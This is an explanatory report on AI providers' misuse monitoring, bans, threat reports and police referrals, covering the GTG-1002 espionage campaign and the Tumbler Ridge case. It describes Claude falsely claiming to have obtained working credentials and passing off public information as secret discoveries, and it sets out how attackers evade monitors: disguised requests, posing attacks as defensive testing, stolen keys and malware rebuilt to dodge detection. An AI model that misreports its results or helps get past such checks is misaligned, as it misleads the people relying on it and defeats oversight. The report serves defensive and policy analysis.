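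The calculation also assumes that the monitors' misses are independent. An attacker who finds a disguise that fools the monitors once may be able to use it every time. If one attacker in ten has a disguise that always works, the chance of catching an attacker can't exceed 90%, no matter how many requests each attacker sends. Redwood Research proposes using monitors that differ from one another. Some would read only the user's request or only the reply, and others would read a version of the text with parts removed or reworded. An attacker would find it hard to test a disguise against all of them, because each failed test could lead to a ban. The proposal is reasonable, but a provider would have to test it. Redwood Research suggests hiring experts in biology and language models to try about 50 varied requests, to check that the monitors almost always catch them.

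Innocent users also send many requests. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a biologist who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The provider can't ban people based on an alarm alone, so a reviewer has to confirm each one. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful requests that reach them, the chance of catching each harmful request falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of catching the attacker within 100 requests falls from 99.4% to 92%.

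The provider must also respond before the attacker has enough answers. An alarm on the tenth request achieves little if the attacker sends the other 90 while the alarm awaits review. Redwood Research therefore suggests suspending users who have many requests awaiting review. That turns a series of flags into a block, which may be a fair compromise if the suspension is short.

A 99.4% chance of catching each attacker may not be enough if there are many of them. With 200 independent attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Redwood Research proposes that the provider improve its monitoring or shut down the biology model if more than three investigations into such attempts are open at once. The proposal assumes that the provider catches some attackers early enough to learn of the threat from the others.

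People can also get around identity checks by using stolen accounts or buying access through resellers. Checking passports would make this harder but would burden every honest user. The whole approach fails against someone who runs an open-weight model at home, as Redwood Research accepts.

Cybercrime is a more favourable case in one respect, because a provider may be able to tolerate many individual misses. Redwood Research suggested that keeping damage below $100 million might only require letting through no more than 100,000 harmful requests, or about $1,000 of damage per request. But the provider would probably have to monitor its main model, where identity checks are harder to require, and a modern agent may do far more than $1,000 of damage in a single session.

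Flagging works best against slow projects by identifiable people who need the provider's model. Providers need blocking to stop someone who can do serious harm with a few requests or doesn't care about losing an account. They face both kinds of attacker. Redwood Research's own plan includes a model trained to refuse and the option of rejecting suspicious requests.

### Deterrence and what a block reveals

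The threat of a ban can discourage users who value their accounts from attempting misuse. If a provider only blocks requests, a user can keep trying without penalty. When each attempt has a 90% chance of being blocked, a user who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first blocked attempt leads to a lasting ban, that chance is only 10%.

Deterrence works only if users know about the monitoring, expect it to catch them and care about the penalty. An employee thinking about defrauding a supplier may drop the idea after learning that the company reviews its AI records, but a criminal with fifty stolen accounts probably won't be deterred. Redwood Research expects bans, lawsuits and prosecution to deter misuse but provides no measurements, so a provider would be unwise to assume a large deterrent effect.

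A visible block helps attackers by showing them which wording failed. If the provider silently flags the request instead, the attacker may keep using a method that the provider has already recognised, and reviewers can collect more evidence. Redwood Research makes the same point about rejecting suspicious requests, but notes that a provider can also watch for users who keep trying and ban them.

The information that a block gives attackers also helps honest users. A penetration tester who sees a block can explain the work, apply for verification or use another tool. If the provider silently flags the request instead, the tester can keep working but has no chance to correct a misunderstanding before a reviewer reads the conversation. A block may also make someone reconsider a harmful plan, which a silent flag cannot do.

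The provider can tell users in general terms that it reviews suspicious activity without revealing which requests it has flagged. This preserves some of the deterrent effect and gives attackers little help. The provider can also wait a few days before banning someone, so that the user can't connect the ban with a particular request. But the user can keep causing harm during those days, so the delay makes sense only if the harm is slow or the provider can limit it in the meantime.

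## What reviewers can do with a finding

Once reviewers confirm that flagged activity was harmful, they can close the account, look for accomplices and earlier cases, help engineers block the next attempt, and warn victims, other companies or the public. Actions that reach more people can prevent more harm, but a mistake also affects more people, so most of these actions need stronger evidence.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a user asked on Monday for a scan of a logistics firm's network and on Thursday how to use a password taken from one of the firm's computers.

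### Warnings, restrictions and bans

A warning needs the least evidence because it does little harm to an innocent user. If the reviewer has seen only Monday's scan, the provider can ask the user whether the firm agreed to it. That may be enough to stop a trainee who didn't know that scanning other people's networks can cause trouble. It will rarely stop a deliberate attacker, who also learns that someone is watching.

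A temporary restriction is suitable when the evidence is incomplete but the harm may be close. The provider can suspend the account for a day, which would make an honest user lose a day's work, or withdraw only the tools that let Claude run commands. The restriction has to come quickly, though. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token (a code that gives software access to a system) to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

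To ban a user, a reviewer needs evidence that would still justify the ban after the user explained the request. Thursday's request is enough unless the user is a penetration tester with a contract, which the reviewer should check first. The ban then prevents any harm that still depends on the provider's model, but the user keeps the scanning script and the password. A provider that also rents out computing power can do more. Google, for example, disables attackers' projects as well as their accounts, which can take away the machines an attack runs on.

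Bans can also punish customers whose access keys have been stolen. Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen customer keys, so the misuse appeared under the customers' names. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, the provider should cancel the key instead of banning the account, tell the customer and let the rest of the customer's work continue.

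### Linked accounts and old records

Reviewers can often use a confirmed case to find other accounts with the same payment card, server or unusual instructions. Each of these links can have an innocent explanation, since colleagues share an office connection and students copy one another's prompts. Reviewers therefore need several independent links before they treat two accounts as part of one operation.

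Closing the right account can stop a large operation. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account, which it attributes to a French advertising agency. The sites looked independent but shared hosting. They had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, though few real readers had responded. Anthropic removed the account before the network built an audience. The ban was unusually effective because the operators had routed all their writing through one account, and a group with forty accounts would have lost much less.

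Reviewers can also use a finding to search stored conversations. They describe the features that made the case recognisable, such as the address of the attacker's server or a scan followed by a question about a stolen password. Software then searches for those features, and people review the matches. Reviewers may find other victims and other attackers, and they learn how long the activity went unnoticed.

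As in live monitoring, most matches can be false when harmful accounts are rare. If a pattern fits 20 harmful accounts and 500 harmless ones, only 4% of the matches are correct. Requiring a second feature that 18 of the harmful accounts and 5 of the harmless ones share raises this to 78%, but misses two harmful accounts. Banning every match without review would still close five harmless accounts.

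A search can't go back further than the records do, and it finds only variations of what the reviewers already understand.

### Turning a finding into a blocking rule

A reviewer has to know what a user did before banning them. A new blocking rule can stop people the provider has never investigated, so the provider also has to know how many harmless users do the same thing before writing one.

This is harder when attackers use ordinary tools. The espionage group described below relied mostly on open-source penetration testing programs, so a rule against those programs would block many professional testers. A better rule might apply to a single operator who works on many targets at once and sends several requests a second for hours. The provider can first run the rule on live traffic without blocking anything and have reviewers check what it would have blocked.

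Anthropic followed this route after an outside tip led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. It removed the account, then built automated detection based on the operation's behaviour. This detection may catch similar operations run from other accounts, but it will gradually become less effective as operators change their habits. A rule that nobody reviews could end up blocking only harmless people who still work in the old way.

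### Warning the victims

Victims can often prevent harm that a ban can't. The logistics firm can change the stolen password today, even if the attacker has moved to another AI model. To warn a victim, the reviewer has to know which organisation is affected and roughly what happened, but not who the attacker is. Providers should be willing to warn a victim on weaker evidence than they would need for a ban, because a mistaken warning takes a security team some hours to check, and a firm that isn't warned could lose its data.

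The warning has to be specific. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist had tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the attacker back in. A victim told only "you have been hacked" might have restored those backups. Useful details include the times of the intrusion, the accounts the attacker used and any hidden access left behind.

Warnings can also be delayed. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, intruders broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The AI provider may know only about the software company, which then has to work out whose data was taken and write to them. A warning may also sit unread in an inbox, as OpenAI's email about Medicare did.

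### Sharing indicators and publishing

Companies can warn each other by sharing indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files. A company that receives a list of these indicators can search its own logs, which the AI provider can't see, for signs of the same attack.

After banning accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, OpenAI shared indicators with other companies to help limit the spread of the network's content, UNITED24 Media reports. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the banned accounts also seem to have written posts for other X and Telegram accounts with no open connection to Rybar. OpenAI couldn't close those X and Telegram accounts itself.

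A good indicator belongs only to the attacker. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who took over an organisation's cloud systems, then used AI agents there to steal thousands of login credentials from others, all in under six hours. The attack came from the organisation's legitimate addresses, so blocking them would also have cut off the first victim.

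Indicators can also go out of date within hours. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. A fingerprint of the old file then won't block the new one, although it can still help a victim discover an earlier break-in.

Publishing a finding reaches victims and investigators whom the provider can't identify. It needs the strongest evidence, especially if the provider accuses a named company or government, because a public accusation is hard to withdraw. The report should include enough detail for defenders to search for the same activity, but too much can show attackers what gave them away. The provider also benefits commercially from looking vigilant or making its models look powerful, so readers have good reason to want evidence they can check.

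### GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic took all these actions in a case it calls GTG-1002. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

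| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Detected the campaign and started investigating |
| The following ten days | Banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", and worked with authorities |
| 13 November 2025 | Published its report |

The group had built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs and presented them as defensive testing. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The activity eventually triggered detection because it was so persistent.

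The attacks were much faster than the investigation. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and start exploring the target's systems, while a person spent two to ten minutes checking its work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes checking the results. Moving through the network in between would have taken more time, but an intrusion could plausibly have finished within a day or two. The investigation took ten days, so it could not have protected an organisation whose data the group stole on the first day.

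Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions. The group had taken login credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data, and evidence suggested that it had passed lasting access to other teams. For these victims, a ban on the group's Claude accounts came too late. They needed a warning so that they could change their passwords and find any hidden access. The bans may have helped the remaining targets more, if they interrupted attacks in progress.

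Anthropic gives no date for the campaign's start, for any individual ban or for any notification, so it is impossible to say how large the difference was. An organisation notified on the second day was in a much better position than one notified on the tenth. Banning accounts during the investigation probably alerted the attackers that they had been found, but with attacks this fast, that was still better than letting them continue until the full extent of the campaign was known.

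Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Reviewers have the same problem, because a transcript in which the model reports a successful break-in doesn't prove that one happened. A provider that relied on it could alarm an organisation for nothing.

Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also informed industry partners.

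### What outsiders could not check

Security researchers criticised the report as soon as it came out. CyberScoop quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who objected that it contained no indicators of compromise and described techniques already possible with existing tools. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information.

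The missing indicators are the more serious complaint. Other defenders use indicators to look for signs of the same attack, as the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. Without them, an organisation that Anthropic had not contacted couldn't check whether the group had been in its network too. Anthropic may have shared indicators privately with its partners, or withheld them to protect victims or an investigation, but this isn't clear from the public report.

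The complaint about familiar techniques is weaker, because Anthropic itself wrote that the group mostly used standard tools. It claimed the attack was new because an AI system had operated them. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about that claim too. Anthropic based its estimate of the attack's autonomy on the speed, volume and pattern of requests in its own records. These are sensible measures, but outsiders have only the estimate and not the records behind it.

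Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 includes indicators for several operations, such as addresses and domains that attackers controlled. Defenders can use these whether or not they accept the company's account of the attacks.

### Two later cases, from OpenAI and Google

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that the company named Dark Clark. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators ran a fake research centre, whose staff in Latin America apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not disclose how many there were.

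The ban came after the operation had had political effects. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of influence, the highest rating it has given so far.

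Losing ChatGPT probably hurt the operators only a little. They used it mainly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. The research centre could continue without it. Exposure may do more damage, because employees who read the news can now find out who pays them. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI also shared its findings with the relevant authorities.

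The reports to superiors gave OpenAI a rare view of what the operators believed they had achieved, but the reports were poor evidence of what had happened. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for. OpenAI had to look for confirmation elsewhere and could not corroborate every claim.

On 16 November 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group published its latest report, which covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' AI tools. *Google威脅情報報告*, an article from Hong Kong's am730, describes the report's most striking case. A system called "exploit_agent", set up with Russian-language tools, compared software before and after a security fix, identified the flaw it removed, and wrote working attack code without human involvement.

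Any organisation that hasn't yet installed the fix could be a victim. No provider could identify and warn them all, so publishing reaches more of them than private notification, and it gives administrators a reason to install fixes faster. Google also disabled accounts involved in the misuse of Gemini and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. But if a system like this can run on a different model, closing its accounts only delays it.

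In an earlier case, Google discovered an attacker who planned to use a zero-day exploit, meaning one for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, in a wide-scale attack. Google believes that the attacker developed the exploit with AI, and says that the discovery "may have prevented" the attack. Google is right to hedge, since nobody can observe an attack that did not take place. But findings that come before the harm are the most useful kind, because potential victims can still protect themselves.

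### Deciding which findings come first

Reviewers can't pursue every finding at once, so they need a way to rank them. In 2026, Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which uses four axes to score jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low or high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | 0 if it adds nothing, 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
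| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public |

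The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops.

Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. For example, a jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, but if that vulnerability is a new and critical flaw in software that millions of people use, the sum would understate the danger. Reviewers can also raise the level if there is no quick way to fix the jailbreak. The rule makes it harder for a company to downplay an embarrassing finding, although the company still chooses the scores that go into the sum.

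Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

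A severity rating needs a date, and reviewers may have to revise it, because publicity can change the score. Once a vulnerability is public, finding it again adds less, so the rating can fall. But publicizing a jailbreak lets more attackers use it, which raises its discoverability score. This is a good reason to publish a software flaw once a fix exists but to keep a working jailbreak confidential until the provider can block it.

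Even if finding a known flaw rates low, exploiting it may not. The system in Google's report attacked flaws that software makers had already fixed, but it could still harm anyone who was slow to update. A jailbreak that made a model write such attacks could score well above zero.

Reviewers can use the scale to rank techniques, but they also have to rank people. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a risk score from 0 to 100 to accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. The score is the sum of the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The researchers chose addition because multiplication would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and reviewers would want to see that case early.

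GTG-1002 scored 100. It had used 30 attack techniques, but so had dozens of medium-risk users, and several low-risk users had tried more. It stood out because it chained the techniques together so that Claude could carry out an attack largely by itself. A review queue sorted by the number of suspicious techniques would have ranked the group much too low.

### Whether bans work

Some banned users come back. In October 2025, OpenAI reported "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. The operation had returned to ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other companies' models.

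A ban can still be worthwhile if the user returns, because returning takes time. Let *d* be the number of days an account operates before the provider bans it, and *g* the number of days the user needs to get started again:

share of time the user is active = d / (d + g)

If an account lasts ten days before it is banned and the user takes three days to replace it, the user is active 77% of the time, and bans prevent less than a quarter of the activity. If the provider finds each new account in two days, the user is active only 40% of the time. If the provider instead makes new accounts harder to obtain, so that replacing one takes ten days, active time falls from 77% to 50%. The hacktivist who rotated through stolen keys could replace a cancelled one almost at once, so cancelling them one at a time would have achieved very little, and finding all the keys together would have worked better.

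Other users move to another model. In their case, the ban prevents harm only if the new model is worse at the task or if switching delays them. OpenAI has found operations that already use several models, and these may lose only part of their process when one company bans them.

Published figures don't show how often any of this happens. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many networks it missed or how many later returned. A rise in the count could mean more misuse or better detection.

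Similar doubts apply to the rise in risk that Guru and colleagues found among banned accounts. The share with a medium or higher risk score grew from about 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year they studied. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this. They also studied only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages don't describe all harmful users or users in general.

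Even detailed cases can leave it unclear whether the misuse succeeded or whether a ban stopped it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes four operations that ended in bans. In three of them, including a recruitment fraud and an attempt to break into security cameras, Anthropic had not confirmed any real-world success. The bans may have stopped these schemes, the schemes may have failed anyway, or they may have succeeded without Anthropic knowing. The fourth, an influence operation, had already engaged with tens of thousands of real social media accounts.

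More useful figures would include the median time from an account's first violation to its ban, and the share of banned groups that reviewers found again within 90 days. Companies could also count the victims they warned before any loss. Attackers would learn little from these figures about how the monitor works. The share of banned groups found again would still understate how many returned, because it would leave out groups that came back unnoticed.

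### When the reviewer is wrong

Suppose a hospital administrator scans the hospital's own network, and an AI provider mistakes the scan for an attack and bans her. She loses access to her work, and her colleagues lose access to theirs if the ban covers the whole organisation. She can get the mistake corrected only if the provider tells her about the ban, explains it and lets her appeal.

A notice that reads only "You violated our cyber policy" gives her nothing to answer. If it mentions her requests on 3 March to scan certain addresses, she can send proof that the hospital owns them. Mentioning the requests reveals little about the monitor, since she already knows what she asked. Evidence that links accounts is more sensitive. If a notice mentioned a shared payment card, a criminal group would learn to use separate cards. In such cases the provider could give the user a more general reason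 and have a second reviewer examine the full evidence.

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of this compulsory for hosting services, which store information their users supply. If a hosting service suspends or closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must usually give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the rule or law the service relied on, and how to challenge the decision.

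Online platforms, which also make users' information available to the public, have further duties. They must let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and they may not rely on software alone to decide those complaints. Users can also go to a certified outside body, though its decisions aren't binding. Small companies are largely exempt from these additional duties.

The Act clearly applies when a social media platform suspends an account after a tip from an AI provider. It is less clear whether it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot. The provider stores the conversation, which resembles hosting, but does not show it to the public, so the rules for platforms may not apply. Those rules fit better where users can publish their conversations or share assistants they have built. An AI provider could avoid the uncertainty by offering everyone the same notice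 and appeal.

Someone other than the first reviewer should decide an appeal, since the first reviewer might simply confirm the original decision. The new reviewer also needs the evidence. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days but accepts appeals for six months, it has to preserve the records behind each ban until the appeal period ends. It will then keep some innocent people's conversations for longer, but without those records the administrator would have to prove her innocence against an accusation that nobody can check.

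Companies can publish how many bans they reverse on appeal, but the number is easy to misread. If a provider bans 100,000 accounts, 3,000 users appeal and 300 win, it has reversed 10% of the appealed bans and 0.3% of all bans. Neither figure is the share of bans that were wrong. Many innocent users may never appeal because they don't know how or have moved to a competitor, and a strict appeals team may reject valid appeals.

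A better method is to have new reviewers examine a random sample of bans without knowing the original verdict. If they find 12 mistakes in 400 cases, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 5%. At a 3% error rate, 100,000 bans would include about 3,000 wrongly banned users, ten times as many as were found through appeals.

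## When reviewers should tell the police

If a provider bans a user by mistake, the user loses access to one company's service, and the company can reverse the ban on appeal. Mistakenly referring a user to the police is more serious because it can lead to a search, an arrest or a forced stay in hospital, none of which the provider can undo. But the police may be the only people who can stop someone who no longer needs the model. Providers therefore set a referral threshold, meaning how strong the evidence of danger must be before reviewers contact the police. OpenAI's threshold became a matter of public dispute after a mass shooting in Canada.

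### Tumbler Ridge, from flag to attack

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from British Columbia, and passed it to human reviewers. According to a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days (summarised in Seal, 2026). About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police. The company concluded that it had not found credible and imminent planning, its threshold for a referral. It banned the account but did not contact the police.

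On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself, Fortune (2026) reported. Five of the eight victims were children aged 11 to 13, and 27 other people were hurt, according to a lawyer's analysis, *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (kylaleelawyer, 2026). Seal's earlier report put the number of injured at about 25.

OpenAI approached the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had not caught. It gave the police that account too.

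The monitor worked in this case, raising a flag about eight months before the attack. It is harder to judge whether the reviewers made a mistake, because OpenAI has not published the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that the company refused to show them to provincial officials, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June 2025. If so, the fault lay in the threshold for telling the police, which excluded a danger that was still months away.

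The ban also stopped OpenAI from monitoring the account, so its reviewers could no longer notice if fantasies there turned into preparations. Nobody else received the information that might have led them to watch for this.

### How OpenAI changed its threshold

OpenAI's earlier rule, published in *Helping people when they need it most*, was that the company "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

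Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's representatives on 24 February 2026 and was disappointed that they offered no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to him two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy committed the company to setting up direct contacts with Canadian police, getting better at recognising banned users who return, and periodically reassessing the thresholds of its automated systems (O'Leary, 2026).

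O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to identify a risk of imminent violence. Experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

That statement concerns the new criteria and does not establish that the original decision broke the old ones. The date of the change is also unclear. O'Leary wrote of steps taken over "the past several months", and OpenAI did not answer Global News's repeated requests for the date. Solomon later said that OpenAI would re-examine old flagged cases under the new criteria and report any that met them to the RCMP. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that OpenAI did not specifically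 confirm this.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for the decision not to call the police. The same month, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) replaced "may refer" with a firmer statement that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but it kept the word "imminent". If OpenAI would now refer an account whose owner attacked eight months later, its reviewers must be reading that word loosely, and outsiders can't tell how loosely.

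OpenAI first gave a figure for its referrals to law enforcement on 30 October 2026, when it reported over 200 between July and September. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not break this figure down by country, type of threat or outcome, or give one for any earlier quarter. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the new criteria increased reporting. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said whether it will contain these figures.

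### The lawsuits

The parents of a girl the attacker critically wounded sued OpenAI in March 2026, and other families followed. A suit filed in April alleges that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI defended its decision by saying it had found no credible and imminent planning. Both accounts could be accurate, because an automated system may attach a label that includes "planning" to a conversation in which reviewers then find no plan. The conversations would be better evidence of planning than the label.

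On 2 September, 30 people who were present at the shooting filed complaints in a federal court in San Francisco. They accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's public image ahead of safety (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

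The province filed its own suit in the same city on 21 September. It accuses OpenAI and Altman of negligence, of aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and of offering a defective product. It wants compensation, including the cost of a new secondary school, and a court order to prevent a repetition. Its central claim is that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy".

All of these claims are still allegations. The claim about the telephone call depends on what the police would have done in June 2025, and little is public about that. In a motion reported on 2 September, OpenAI had asked the judge to send the earlier suits to Canada because the police officers, mental health workers and much of the evidence on causation are there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The motion predates the province's suit, but OpenAI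 could make the same argument against that suit. According to the lawyer's analysis, the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

### The Florida referral

Anthropic contacted the police in a case with more explicit statements. According to the arrest report, a Claude user wrote on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office in Lee County, Florida, and the next day mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring sent the conversation to human reviewers, who reported it. Deputies detained a woman at her home without incident. Court records include a felony charge dated 30 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*.

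According to the sheriff, the woman said she used the AI as a diary. She had a court date in November, and the accusation was unproven when Financiarul's *O femeie din Florida a fost arestată* reported it. A named target and a newly acquired gun would probably have met OpenAI's threshold for calling the police too, so her case doesn't show that Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to call them.

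The charge also raises the question of whether the Florida law covers chats with an AI. According to Business Today, the law applies to written threats of a mass shooting that someone sends or posts in a way that lets another person view them. A chat might qualify where a private diary usually would not, because the provider's reviewers can read it, though the person who wrote it may not have known that anyone would.

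Several other conversations reached the police in 2026. The table draws on Tom's Hardware, Rijo and Particle News. Particle News is a news aggregator, and its account of the Strasbourg case is the least certain.

| Place and date | How local police heard | What the user allegedly wrote | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, March | OpenAI told the FBI | That he would kill his ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
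| Strasbourg, April | The FBI told French police | A question about getting a gun to kill an intelligence agent | Arrest by an elite police unit, no weapon found, case dropped, forced stay in hospital |
| Brazil, June | OpenAI told the FBI, which told the justice ministry | Plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers | 54 days in custody, then release with an electronic tag; he denies guilt |
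| San Antonio, August | The FBI told the police | Questions to Claude about shooting at a nearby elementary school | Arrest on a felony charge |
| San Francisco, August | Anthropic told the police | A threat to Anthropic's chief executive, and a claim to have bought a rifle | No arrest or charge |

Only the ex-girlfriend case is known to have ended in a conviction. The man told ChatGPT he would kill her by the end of the month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He pleaded guilty to charges that included making written threats, but his plea doesn't prove he would have carried them out. OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and it linked to reports of two cases as evidence, including the contested one in Brazil. The claim may be true, but prevented attacks are hard to identify, and two examples out of more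 than 200 referrals can't show how often they disrupt plots.

In Strasbourg, prosecutors dropped the case because the man had only asked an AI questions. Reporting him was not necessarily a mistake, since he had a history of psychiatric problems and may have needed help. A reviewer has to judge whether someone is dangerous, which is separate from whether the conversation is a crime.

### What the law requires and what it permits

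In the United States, federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Providers do not have to search for the material, but they must report it once they learn of it and then preserve the contents of the report for a year.

A mandatory duty to report works comparatively well for child sexual abuse images because possessing or sharing them is itself the crime. A reviewer only has to recognise what the image shows, not predict what anyone will do. Better software can also reduce mistakes. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a new OpenAI classifier, in early tests, flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones. Each flag was about twice as likely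 to be right. No comparable improvement is in sight for threats, because whether the user will act may not be settled when they write the message.

Federal law contains no similar general duty to report a threat of murder. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what providers of communication and storage services may disclose about their customers, but a provider may give the police the contents of a conversation if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Courts have not settled how far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. If it does not cover them, the company has more freedom to disclose them, subject to its own privacy policy and other laws.

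The exception protects a provider that calls the police, but it does not require anyone to call. It also suits sudden dangers better than slow ones. A provider that believed an attack was eight months away might struggle to argue that it had to disclose without delay.

Companies' policies can be broader or narrower than this. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure that is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. Anthropic's report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergency disclosures, death or serious physical injury. The report lists no emergency requests from the police in the second half of 2025. But it leaves out referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative, so readers can't tell from it how often Anthropic contacted the police.

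The European Union goes further for hosting services. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if information it becomes aware of makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety, and must give them all the relevant information it has. This applies whether the crime has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. If the service can't tell which member state is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

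Article 18 applies to small companies and does not require the danger to be imminent. Suspicion is a lower standard than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". If the June 2025 case had arisen in France, the employees who wanted to call the police might well have had the kind of suspicion that triggers the duty.

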